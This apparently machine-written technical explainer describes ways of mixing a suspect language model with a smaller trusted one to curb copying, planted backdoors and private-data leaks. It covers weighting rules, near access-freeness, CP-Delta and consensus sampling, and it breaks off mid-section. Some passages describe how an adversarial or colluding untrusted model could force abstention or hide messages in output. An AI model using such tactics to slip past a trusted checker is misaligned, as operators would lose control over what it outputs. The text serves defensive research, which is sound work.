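# Adaptive weights for mixing a suspect language model with a trusted one, and tuning them from feedback

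## What mixing a suspect model with a trusted one means

Mixing a suspect language model with a trusted one means generating text by combining both models' predictions for every word. The suspect model is more capable, but its training data may have included copyrighted books, text that somebody planted to corrupt it, or people's private details. The trusted model is usually much smaller, and its developers chose its training data to avoid the harm in question. The suspect weight, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the suspect model's predictions count. The trusted model's predictions get the remaining weight, 1 − α. Papers on the subject also call the suspect model untrusted or risky, and the trusted model benign or safe.

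When α = 1, the output is the suspect model's, including its harms, and when α = 0, it is the trusted model's, which is free of those harms but often not very useful. The practical problem is choosing a weight between these extremes and deciding whether it should vary between users, between words, or in response to how earlier answers turned out.

### How two models choose one token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. From the text so far it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

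p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The result is the next-token distribution. The program draws a token from it, adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens and the prompt is the opening of a famous novel. One token is the word that comes next in the book, and the other two are plausible alternatives. A suspect model that has memorised the novel might give them logits of 4, 1 and 0, which become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution and reduces the probability of the book's word to 0.736, while lowering it to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and increases that probability to 0.997.

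Now take a trusted model whose training data did not contain the novel, with logits of 0, 1 and 0. It gives the book's word only 0.212. To mix the two, the program feeds the same text to both models and combines their predictions before drawing a token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, do this on the logits:

z_mixed = α · z_suspect + (1 − α) · z_trusted

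With α at 0.5 the mixed logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the book's word gets 0.665. The program draws one token from the mixed distribution, and that token joins the text that goes into both models at the next step. (Averaging the probabilities themselves is another possible rule, and it gives different numbers.)

The fall from 0.936 to 0.665 compounds over a passage, because copying it requires producing the book's next token at every step. If those probabilities held for 20 tokens in a row, the suspect model alone would reproduce the passage about 27% of the time, and the mixture about once in 3,500 attempts. Real probabilities change from token to token, so these rates are not a forecast. Because of this compounding, mixing protects much better against harms that consist of long exact strings than against harms that fit into one or two tokens.

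### Why pair a strong model with a weak one

Li and colleagues list three harms that come from training on uncurated web text. The model may reproduce protected text. It may give a response planted by an attacker, who added material to the training data so that a certain prompt triggers a certain answer (data poisoning). Or it may reveal personal data such as email addresses, phone numbers and passwords.

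Fixing the problem by cleaning the data and retraining is prohibitively expensive for the largest models, as He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchored Decoding*. It also lowers quality, since copyrighted writing is usually better than the average web page. A developer can curate a small dataset, but a small dataset supports only a small model. He and colleagues trained one, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. When they had it write biographies, search results supported only about 9% of its factual claims. A larger model trained on openly licensed text, Comma 7B, reached 16%, and hardly anyone would deploy either model on its own.

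Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout all reproduced text verbatim when He and colleagues prompted them with excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright in the United States. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and language models had probably memorised the novels. Both choices make memorisation easier to see, so the rates do not apply directly to a chat assistant answering ordinary questions.

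"Trusted" means only that somebody has grounds to believe a model is free of one named harm. A model's small size is not sufficient grounds, because Li and colleagues note that most public small models come from much the same web data as the large ones and may have the same problems. For their experiments, they planted the harms in the larger models and counted the untouched small models as benign. That is fair for an experiment but doesn't help an operator who has to find a clean model. Instead, He and colleagues rely on documented training data, though they warn that openly licensed text can still contain protected fragments, such as famous quotations in blog posts.

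Mixing cannot remove a harm that the two models share. The mixture gives each token at least the lower of the two models' probabilities, whatever the value of α and whether the program averages logits or probabilities. In the example above, the probability of the book's word can never fall below 0.212. If both models give a probability of 0.9 to the next digit of somebody's phone number, every mixture gives it at least 0.9.

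Mixing can also suppress useful knowledge, because a low probability from the trusted model may mean either that the suspect model is reciting a memorised passage or only that it has picked up a rare fact the smaller model lacks. He and colleagues concede that their method can suppress both. They expect the loss of useful knowledge to shrink as the trusted model gets closer to the suspect one in ability.

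### Measuring the distance between two models

Any claim that a mixture stays "close" to the trusted model needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution p from a distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

For each token that p would produce, we calculate how many times more probable it is under p than under q. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The figures below are for the three-word example, with the trusted model as q.

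| Suspect weight α | Book's word | Second word | Third word | KL from trusted model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0 |

The divergence between two models depends on the order in which they are compared. The divergence of the suspect model from the trusted one is 1.23 nats, while that of the trusted model from the suspect one is 1.67. Work on mixing mostly uses the divergence of the output from the trusted model, because the concern is output that the trusted model would rarely have produced.

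### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this kind of distance into a formal standard. They started from American copyright law, under which a plaintiff must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. For each protected work C, their definition calls for a "safe" model, trained without access to C. A model p is then k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

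Δ( p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x) ) ≤ k

where Δ is a chosen divergence and both distributions range over whole outputs, not single tokens. Vyas and colleagues suggest several sources for the safe model. A developer could retrain with C left out, or split the data in two and use the model from the half that lacks C, or train on a small "golden dataset" that people have checked closely. The trusted model in a mixture is a case of the last of these, and it serves for every protected work at once, provided that its data excluded them all.

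The value of the definition lies in a bound. Let Δ be the maximum divergence, meaning the logarithm of the largest ratio p(y)/safe_C(y) over all outputs y that p can produce. Vyas and colleagues take logarithms to base 2, so k is in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Then

probability that p copies C ≤ 2^k × probability that the safe model copies C

A model that has never had access to a long passage will almost never produce it by accident. If the chance is one in a trillion, a k of 10 bits limits the mixture's chance to about one in a billion, which is reassuring. But with k at 40 bits, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the chance at all. Calling a system "near access-free" is therefore uninformative without the value of k.

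Bounding the KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average log-ratio, which can still be large in rare cases. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar bound for KL only by also assuming that the log-ratio stays near its mean with high probability, and their bound includes an error term for when it doesn't. The paper by He and colleagues mainly uses KL and describes its guarantee as average-case.

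*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-freeness leaves two gaps. First, it limits leakage to k bits per prompt, which does not limit what a user can extract over many prompts. Cohen constructs a model that satisfies the definition for any k, however small, yet lets a user recover the whole training set by asking often enough. Second, a user can obtain a work by describing only its ideas, which copyright does not protect, without using any of its wording. Cohen shows that an algorithm from Vyas and colleagues, whose k varies with the prompt, will answer such a prompt with the work itself, word for word, if the underlying training method is suitably perverse. The k for that prompt is then too large for the bound to be meaningful. Both constructions are deliberately hostile, and Cohen allows that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural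 settings.

It is also uncertain how far courts will accept the approach of Vyas and colleagues, who leave the question open. Cohen reports an objection from the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work cannot defend the copying by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

The standard does not transfer neatly to private data either. Vyas and colleagues say that they do not address privacy. A leak of a few bits is unlikely to infringe a copyright but can seriously breach someone's privacy. A random ten-digit phone number holds only about 33 bits, so a limit that is strict for a chapter of a novel could allow the entire number to leak.

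### What the method needs

To mix the models, an operator needs the token probabilities, or the logits behind them, from both models at every step. A service that returns only finished text does not provide these. But mixing requires no retraining and no access to the suspect model's training data, so an operator can add it to an existing model that does.

The two models must also divide text in the same way, which is the job of the tokenizer. If one model has a single token where the other has two, their logits do not correspond. Li and colleagues require a shared tokenizer and argue that a developer can build a matching small model fairly cheaply. He and colleagues built such a model, TinyComma, which uses the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. For pairs with different tokenizers, the same team works with bytes, the units in which computers store text, each with only 256 possible values. A procedure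 called ByteSampler converts each model's token probabilities into exact probabilities for the next byte, and the program mixes those. This takes more steps, since an English token is about four bytes long.

Mixing also requires a forward pass (one run of the network) through each model for every token. This adds little computation when the trusted model is small. He and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 billion arithmetic operations per token and that TinyComma adds 3.6 billion, or 2.6%. The measured slowdown was larger, with generation taking about 1.1 times as long, which they attribute to memory traffic and keeping the two models in step. The arithmetic grows with the number of parameters, so a trusted model half the size of the suspect one would increase it by about 50%.

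### What can move the weight

Someone can set α by hand before generation starts and keep it fixed for the whole answer. This requires no change to either model, and an operator can offer different users different settings with the same pair of models.

The weight can also depend on the text so far. For example, a program might let the suspect model start a sentence and then switch to the trusted one before any copied passage gets long.

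With a formal limit, the operator instead sets a divergence budget, which is the largest KL divergence from the trusted model that the combined output may have. At each token, the program calculates how much weight the budget allows it to give the suspect model. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, uses this kind of limit.

The weight can also depend on feedback signals, which are scores, ratings or reports that arrive after one answer and change the weight for later ones. Hand settings, text-based rules and budgets can work with just the two models' predictions and a few numbers the operator chose. Feedback adds an outside judge, who may be mistaken and whom someone may try to fool. A run of undeserved good scores could push α towards 1, giving the suspect model control of the output.

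Li and colleagues and He and colleagues set or scheduled the weights in their experiments at generation time, and neither group tuned a weight from ratings of earlier answers. Support for tuning weights from feedback comes mainly from the mathematics of online learning, the study of rules that update after each new result, and from experience with other systems.

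## Choose a rule for combining the two predictions

Different rules for combining the two models' predictions give harmful tokens very different probabilities, even with the same models and the same weight. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. Token A is harmful (it might be the next word of a memorised passage), while B and C are harmless. The suspect model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the trusted model gives them 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40. The table compares three rules. The first two are mixtures that weight the models equally. The third takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and rescales the results to sum to one, so it has no weight to set.

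| | A (harmful) | B | C | KL from trusted model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model alone | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 3.83 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.455 | 0.335 | 0.210 | 1.41 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.236 | 0.541 | 0.223 | 0.57 |
| Smaller probability, rescaled | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.21 |
| Trusted model alone | 0.010 | 0.590 | 0.400 | 0 |

### Averaging the probabilities

The arithmetic mixture is the weighted average of the two probabilities:

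p(y) = α · p_suspect(y) + (1 − α) · p_trusted(y)

At equal weights, A gets half of 0.90 plus half of 0.01, which is 0.455.

The program could get the same result without averaging. For each token, it would pick one model at random, choosing the suspect model with probability α, and draw the token from that model. With α at 0.5, it picks the suspect model and gets A with probability 0.45, and it picks the trusted model and gets A with probability 0.005, so the total probability of A is again 0.455. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove this for any number of models and use it to save computation, because only the chosen model has to run. If a model hasn't been chosen for several tokens, it processes them all in a single pass the next time it is chosen. They measured speed-ups of 1.78 to 2.68 times over ordinary averaging.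 The equivalence holds only if the program samples its tokens rather than always taking the most probable one.

This equivalence is bad for safety because whenever the program picks the suspect model, the trusted model has no influence on the token. Even if the trusted model gave A a probability of zero, A would still come up 45% of the time. Cutting α to 0.1 leaves A's probability at about 0.10. The probability of a harmful token falls roughly in proportion to α, and never below α times the probability the suspect model gives it.

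### Averaging the log-probabilities

The geometric mixture multiplies the two probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then renormalises:

p(y) = p_suspect(y)^α · p_trusted(y)^(1 − α) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary. This is the same rule as the weighted average of logits that Li and colleagues use, provided both models run at the same temperature. A logit is a log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the constant disappears on renormalising. (With weights that do not sum to one, the rule would also sharpen or flatten the result.)

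At equal weights, the numerator for A is the square root of 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.095. For B it is 0.217 and for C 0.089. The three numerators add up to 0.402, so A's probability is 0.095 / 0.402, or 0.236, about half its probability under the arithmetic mixture.

Multiplying the predictions lets the trusted model make a token unlikely even when the suspect model favors it. If the trusted model assigned A a probability of zero, the geometric mixture would never produce A at any α below 1. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the size of the effect depends on how improbable the trusted model finds the token. If it gave A a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to B, the geometric mixture would give A about 0.03. The arithmetic mixture would barely change, from 0.455 to 0.450.

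The veto also weakens as α rises, and faster than one might expect:

| Suspect weight α | A under the arithmetic mixture | A under the geometric mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
| 0.75 | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.822 |

When α is above about 0.85, the geometric mixture in this example is slightly worse than the arithmetic one, because the suspect model also has a veto. At α = 0.9, the arithmetic mixture adds a tenth of the trusted model's high probabilities for B and C, while the geometric mixture multiplies those high probabilities by the suspect model's low ones. An operator who wants the trusted model to have a strong veto therefore has to keep α well below 1.

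There is a more general way to see the difference between the two mixtures. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that each one minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, and that the two sums differ only in the order of comparison. The geometric mixture is the distribution p that minimises

α · KL(p ‖ p_suspect) + (1 − α) · KL(p ‖ p_trusted)

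These divergences are large when p produces tokens that one of the models would rarely produce, so the best p concentrates on tokens to which both models give reasonable probability. The arithmetic mixture minimises the same sum with the arguments of each divergence reversed, giving KL(p_suspect ‖ p) and KL(p_trusted ‖ p). Those divergences are large when p leaves out something that one of the models would write, so the best p covers everything either model would write, including the suspect model's harmful output. The geometric mixture's sum therefore penalises tokens that the trusted model would rarely produce, while the arithmetic mixture's sum does not.

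Chan and colleagues also treat both mixtures as cases of the generalised mean, where the combined probability is proportional to (Σ w · p^τ)^(1/τ), and w and p are each model's weight and probability. Setting τ to 1 gives the arithmetic mixture, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric one. As τ goes to minus infinity, the weights stop mattering and the result depends only on the smaller probability.

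### Taking the smaller probability

The rule of taking the smaller probability comes from CP-Δ, an algorithm that Vyas and colleagues designed to satisfy near access-freeness. (CP stands for copy protection and Δ for the chosen divergence.) CP-Δ can combine two models trained on separate halves of the data, so it doesn't need a clean model. Both models may have memorised protected works, but each work is in only one half, so one of the models has never seen it.

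To limit the maximum divergence, CP-Δ takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and divides by Z, the sum of these smaller probabilities. To limit the KL divergence, it uses the equal-weight geometric mixture.

In the first version, the smaller of the two probabilities is no larger than either of them, so after division by Z, no output can be more than 1/Z times as probable as it was under either model. This proves that k is at most log₂(1/Z) bits. Z measures how much the two models overlap, from 0 if they have no output in common to 1 if they are identical. In the three-token example, Z is 0.11, so A can be at most about 9 times as probable as under the trusted model, and k is 3.2 bits.

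For the geometric version, Vyas and colleagues show that the KL divergences from the two models add up to 2 · log₂(1/Z), where Z is here the geometric mixture's normalising sum. In the example, the total is 2.6 bits, including 0.8 bits for the divergence from the trusted model.

They illustrate both versions with two models that each recite a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behave identically. Each model gives the other's memorised work zero probability, so both versions remove the two works and leave only the shared behaviour. An arithmetic mixture would still recite each work a quarter of the time.

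Li and colleagues point out that pairing a suspect model with a trusted one approximately meets the conditions for CP-Δ, because only the suspect model has seen the uncurated data. The bound can still be loose if the two models differ a lot. Vyas and colleagues applied CP-Δ token by token to two 350-million-parameter models trained on separate parts of a web-text dataset. As a share of the next token's entropy (a measure of its unpredictability), the average bound on k was only 7% for the minimum version and 1.7% for the geometric version. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than the originals. But the originals shared a design and learned from the same kind of text. The predictions of a large suspect model and a small trusted one trained on different data would usually overlap less.

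*Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) concludes that CP-Δ has drawbacks that make it infeasible in many practical deployments. Vyas and colleagues themselves concede that it may be hard to compute for neural text models, since Z is a sum over every possible output. They offer another algorithm, CP-k, which avoids the sum by drawing a complete answer from one model and accepting it only if it isn't too much more probable there than under the safe models. A smoothed version accepts an answer from the suspect model with probability

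min(1, 2^k · p_trusted(y) / p_suspect(y))

and draws again after a rejection. With k at 0, its accepted answers follow the minimum rule exactly. CP-k has had a mixed reception. Cohen cites an attack named VA3 as good evidence that it may not prevent infringement.

### Token by token or answer by answer

The guarantees for CP-Δ apply to whole answers, but a program that mixes the models during generation has to combine their predictions and renormalise at every token. For the geometric mixture, this gives a different result from multiplying the two models' probabilities for the complete answer and renormalising once.

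Suppose an answer opens with one of two words, and both models give each word a probability of 0.5. After the first word, the models agree completely on how to continue. After the second, they choose between A, B and C with the probabilities above. If the program mixes the models token by token with equal weights, it picks the second word half the time and then picks A with probability 0.236, so the probability of an answer containing A is 0.118. If it instead multiplies the probabilities of whole answers, every answer that starts with the second word becomes less likely, because the models disagree about what follows, and the probability of an answer containing A falls to 0.068. The token-by-token program can't take that later disagreement into account when it picks the opening word, and once it has picked the second word, it must still choose A, B or C.

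Chan and colleagues demonstrated the gap with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and used the token-by-token product of the two predictions to find 200 completions that should suit both. They then scored each completion by the token-by-token product and by the product of its whole-string probabilities. As a check, they measured each completion's probability after a prompt for a favourite "physicist and author". The whole-string scores correlated with this probability at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090, which was not statistically significant. "Carl Sagan" did relatively better under the whole-string product, while the token-by-token product favoured fillers such as "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. This is a toy test of one model with two prompts, but the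 cause of the gap, renormalising at every step, is present in any geometric mixture that works token by token.

Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to get closer to the whole-answer mixture. The program writes several partial answers in parallel (ten in most of their tests) and gives each one a weight that corrects for the token-by-token renormalising. It periodically drops low-weight partial answers and duplicates high-weight ones. Keeping more partial answers brings the result closer to the whole-answer mixture, but each one needs its own runs of both models.

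Applying the arithmetic mixture to whole answers instead of single tokens is much worse for safety, because it amounts to picking one model at random and letting it write the entire answer. Suppose every token in a 20-token passage has the probabilities of token A. Picking a model for each token reproduces the passage about once in 7 million attempts, because the harmful token has to come up 20 times in a row, while picking one model for the whole answer reproduces it 6% of the time. The harm rate of a whole-answer arithmetic mixture is the weighted average of the two models' harm rates.

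The same holds for accuracy, so a whole-answer arithmetic mixture can never be more accurate than the better of its two models. Geometric and minimum mixtures can be more accurate than both models, and Chan and colleagues found that they often were in tests with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The minimum rule did best overall. The models were fairly close in size, though some differed substantially in accuracy, and the tests did not measure harm. Mixing by agreement therefore need not lower quality, but it still could if the trusted model is many times smaller than the suspect one.

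Averaging token by token can also cause errors when the models have different tokenizers. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name "Sofia". If one model's tokenizer splits the name and the mixture writes "So" first, a model that has "Sofia" as a single token must continue from a fragment it would almost never receive as input, and its next prediction may be nonsense. These errors accumulate in long answers. Two models solved 72.4% and 74.8% of the problems in a mathematics test on their own, but averaging their predictions at every token lowered the score to 59.6%. Averaging only where the token boundaries lined up and the models disagreed raised it to 77.6%. Building the trusted model with the suspect model's tokenizer avoids this problem.

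### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the minimum rule to any number of models, including cases where nobody knows which of them are safe. The operator chooses s, the number of models to assume safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The program then works on complete answers:

1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it.
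2. It computes the probability of that answer under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them.
4. After a rejection it starts again, and after R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

With two models, one of them assumed safe, the program accepts an answer with probability equal to the smaller of the models' two probabilities for it, divided by their average. If A, B and C are complete answers, the program draws A with probability 0.455 and accepts it with probability 0.01/0.455, or about 2%. It accepts B about 24% of the time and C about 10%. Multiplying the chance of drawing an answer by the chance of accepting it cancels the average and leaves the smaller probability, which is 0.01 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C.

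Each draw is therefore accepted with probability 0.11. Among accepted answers, the share of A is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09, exactly as under the minimum rule. With R set to 10, all ten draws are rejected with probability 0.89^10, so the program abstains about 31% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful answers, the probability of returning one of them is at most R times the average probability that the s safest models assign to that set. For a suspect and a trusted model, the bound is R times the trusted model's own risk, provided that the trusted model is the safer one. In the example, each attempt returns A with a probability of at most 0.01, so ten attempts return it with a probability of at most 0.10. The actual probability is 0.063. With a single attempt, the risk would be 0.01, the same as the trusted model's, but the program would abstain 89% of the time.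 With 50 attempts, it would almost never abstain, but the risk would rise to 0.091.

The bound holds even if an adversary controls all the other models, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise or define harm. That matters because some harms, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image, are provably undetectable from the output alone. However, the bound is relative to the trusted model's risk, so a prompt that tricks that model into a harmful answer also raises the limit. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), which often work on many models. Like near access-freeness, the bound applies to one prompt at a time, so leakage can build up over repeated requests.

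The weakness of this rule is that it may abstain too often. Kalai and colleagues can guarantee a low abstention rate only if a majority of the models are safe and overlap enough. With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. A suspect model and a trusted one do not make a safe majority, so the guarantee does not apply, and they note that an adversary can force abstention when s is 1. The suspect model can do this by giving almost no probability to anything the trusted model would write.

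Unlike in the general case, the operator of a pair knows which model is trusted, so the program can return an answer from that model instead of abstaining. This raises the bound on risk from R times to at most R + 1 times the trusted model's risk. An adversary can lower the quality of the answers to the trusted model's level but can't stop the service.

Even benign models may overlap very little, because small differences in word choice or punctuation multiply over a long answer. Suppose two models are so alike that Z for their equal-weight geometric mixture is 0.99 at every token, compared with 0.40 in the example. Over 500 tokens, these values multiply to 0.0066, which is an upper bound on the overlap of the whole answers. Consensus sampling would then need at least 150 draws on average to return one answer. Kalai and colleagues see low overlap as the central obstacle for current language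 models and suggest ways to increase overlap. For example, a large model could pass short hints to a small trusted model, which would then write the answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining often and for its weakness when unsafe models collude, and proposes a variant that never abstains.

Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on images from three sources. Two were ordinary runs of Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens, and the third used the same model to hide a made-up credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s set to 2 never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could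 still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. A large suspect model and a small trusted one would overlap far less.

### What speaks for each rule

The arithmetic mixture preserves more of what only the suspect model has learned. If A is a rare fact and not part of a memorised passage, the arithmetic mixture produces it 45.5% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the geometric mixture and 9.1% for the minimum rule. It also needs the least computation, since only one model has to run for each token. It suits an operator who can accept some harm at each token and mainly wants to prevent long exact copies.

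The geometric mixture is a sensible default for most uses. It always returns an answer, needs only one pass through each model per token, and has a weight that shifts the output smoothly from one model to the other. Li and colleagues also tested it on nine models with up to 15.5 billion parameters, which is more testing on this problem than the other rules have had. Its main weakness is that it vetoes harmful tokens only if the trusted model gives them very low probabilities and α stays moderate. The CP-Δ bound on whole answers also doesn't automatically hold when the program applies the mixture token by token.

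Of the three rules, only consensus sampling has a proven limit on the harm in a complete answer that holds whatever the suspect model does. However, it requires repeated draws and sometimes returns no answer. It has no α, so the operator can adjust only R. It best suits short or tightly constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, where two models have a realistic chance of agreeing.

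## Keep the two weights summing to one

The weights α and 1 − α always sum to one. An operator could instead tune two separate weights, a for the suspect model and b for the trusted one. Dropping the constraint affects the arithmetic and geometric mixtures differently.

The weights in an arithmetic mixture must sum to one for the result to be a probability distribution. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so the mixture's probabilities sum to a + b. Weights of 0.5 and 0.7 would give probabilities that total 1.2. Dividing by 1.2 fixes this, but gives the same result as using weights of 0.417 and 0.583 from the start. The weights also can't be negative. Weights of 1.1 and −0.1 sum to one, but in the example with tokens A, B and C they would give C a probability of −0.018.

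A geometric mixture renormalises anyway, so any pair of weights gives a valid distribution. The sum still matters, though. If s = a + b, then

p_suspect^a · p_trusted^b = (p_suspect^(a/s) · p_trusted^(b/s))^s

The part in brackets is an ordinary geometric mixture with weights that sum to one. Raising it to the power s and renormalising is the same as running the mixture at temperature 1/s, so the distribution gets sharper when the sum is above one and flatter when it is below one.

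| Exponents (suspect, trusted) | Sum | Temperature | A (harmful) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.287 | 0.434 | 0.279 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.541 | 0.223 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.735 | 0.125 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.627 | 0.283 | 0.091 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.817 | 0.166 | 0.017 |

Doubling both exponents makes the most probable token even more probable. At equal weights that token is B, so the probability of A falls from 0.236 to 0.140, which can be mistaken for a safety gain. At a ratio of three to one, A is the most probable token, and the same doubling raises its probability from 0.627 to 0.817.

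The distortion is clearest when the two models agree completely. If both assign probability 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another, any weights that sum to one preserve those probabilities. Weights of one each change them to 0.988 and 0.012, which is more confident than either model.

Letting the sum vary would be a particular problem when tuning from a score, because temperature affects both quality and copying. Li and colleagues ran the same mixture of two code models, with α at 0.6, at several temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2, which is equivalent to multiplying both weights by four, raised the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 29.4% to 32.2%. It also raised the average number of four-token matches with the planted code from 0.57 to 1.39. A tuning rule that rewarded first-attempt success could therefore increase both weights, and so increase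 copying, without changing the balance between the models. An operator who wants to adjust the temperature should use a separate setting.

### A missing square root

The paper by Li and colleagues contains two versions of the geometric mixture that differ in this way. Their first equation multiplies the two models' probabilities and renormalises, so each exponent is one. They then describe this as equivalent to averaging the two logits, which would make each exponent one half. But multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding the logits, which gives twice their average. The product is therefore the averaged version at half the temperature, and it gives A a probability of 0.140 instead of 0.236.

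The version with the square root is the right one. Vyas and colleagues take the square root of the product in CP-Δ, the original algorithm, and their proof depends on it. The square root also brings the output closer to the two models overall. In the three-token example, the KL divergences from the two models add up to 1.82 nats with the square root and 1.98 without it. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) also describes the token-by-token version of CP-Δ as having weights of one half each.

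The slip does not seem to affect the experiments. Li and colleagues introduce two scaling factors to allow for models that run at different temperatures, but in their tests they set the second to 1 − α.

### Why the constraint appears by itself

The constraint also follows from a natural way of choosing the weights. Suppose we want an output distribution p that is not too far from either model, so we minimise the larger of KL(p ‖ p_suspect) and KL(p ‖ p_trusted). Equivalently, we find the smallest t for which some p keeps both divergences at or below t.

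The standard method is to give each limit a multiplier, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the limit affects the answer. With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for the two limits, and μ for the requirement that p sums to one, we look for a point where the derivatives of this expression are zero:

t + λ₁ · (KL(p ‖ p_suspect) − t) + λ₂ · (KL(p ‖ p_trusted) − t) + μ · (Σ_y p(y) − 1)

The derivative with respect to t is 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. Setting it to zero gives λ₁ + λ₂ = 1. The derivative with respect to the probability of a single token y gives

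λ₁ · (ln p(y) − ln p_suspect(y) + 1) + λ₂ · (ln p(y) − ln p_trusted(y) + 1) + μ = 0

Since the multipliers sum to one, this simplifies to

ln p(y) = λ₁ · ln p_suspect(y) + λ₂ · ln p_trusted(y) + constant

This is the geometric mixture, with the multipliers as its weights. The weights sum to one because the same bound t applies to both divergences.

In the three-token example, equal weights leave the output 1.25 nats from the suspect model and 0.57 from the trusted one. Setting α to about 0.57 minimises the larger of the two divergences, making both 0.94 nats. This raises the probability of A to about 0.34, because the calculation penalises distance from both models equally. An equal penalty makes sense when each model has memorised different works, but an operator with one suspect and one trusted model has no safety reason to stay close to the suspect one.

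### A search that ignores the constraint

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces CP-Fuse, which combines two models trained on separate sets of protected works and solves a version of this problem at every token. It adds terms for the text so far to the two divergences, which together shift weight away from the model that has dominated the answer. These terms are fixed by the time the program picks the next token, so the derivation above still holds and the best weights still sum to one.

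In their published result, they state only that neither weight is negative, and they search over the two weights independently. For each weight they try ten values from 0 up to 2 and nine from 2 to 10, which makes 361 pairs. If the values are evenly spaced within each range, only six of those pairs sum to one.

At the first token of an answer in our example, the best of those six pairs is 0.6 for the suspect model and 0.4 for the trusted one, and the larger of the two divergences is 1.11 nats. The pair 0.8 and 0.6 lowers this to 0.97, even though it sums to 1.4. A coarse grid can thus favour a pair that breaks the constraint, because a little sharpening makes up for not having the right ratio. Searching α alone in steps of 0.01 takes 101 trials and lowers the larger divergence to 0.95.

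Abad and colleagues found that the search takes about 0.4 milliseconds per token, so saving computation is not a strong reason to change it. They also tried a coarser grid, with two values below 2 instead of ten. This raised Llama 2's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) from 1.67 to 2.52 on test prompts, but lowered it slightly for two other models. They did not test a search restricted to weights that sum to one.

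The sum also matters less in their main experiments because they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which token is most probable, so only their ratio affects the choice at each step. The constraint can still change the outcome if it leads the search to a different ratio. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 have a ratio of 1.33, while 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5. The sum matters directly when the program samples its tokens. Abad and colleagues also ran tests at a sampling temperature of 1.3, which a pair of weights summing to 1.3 would cancel exactly.

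### Three ways to keep the constraint while tuning

With two models, fixing the sum leaves one free number. The mixed logits can then be written as

z_mixed = z_trusted + α · (z_suspect − z_trusted)

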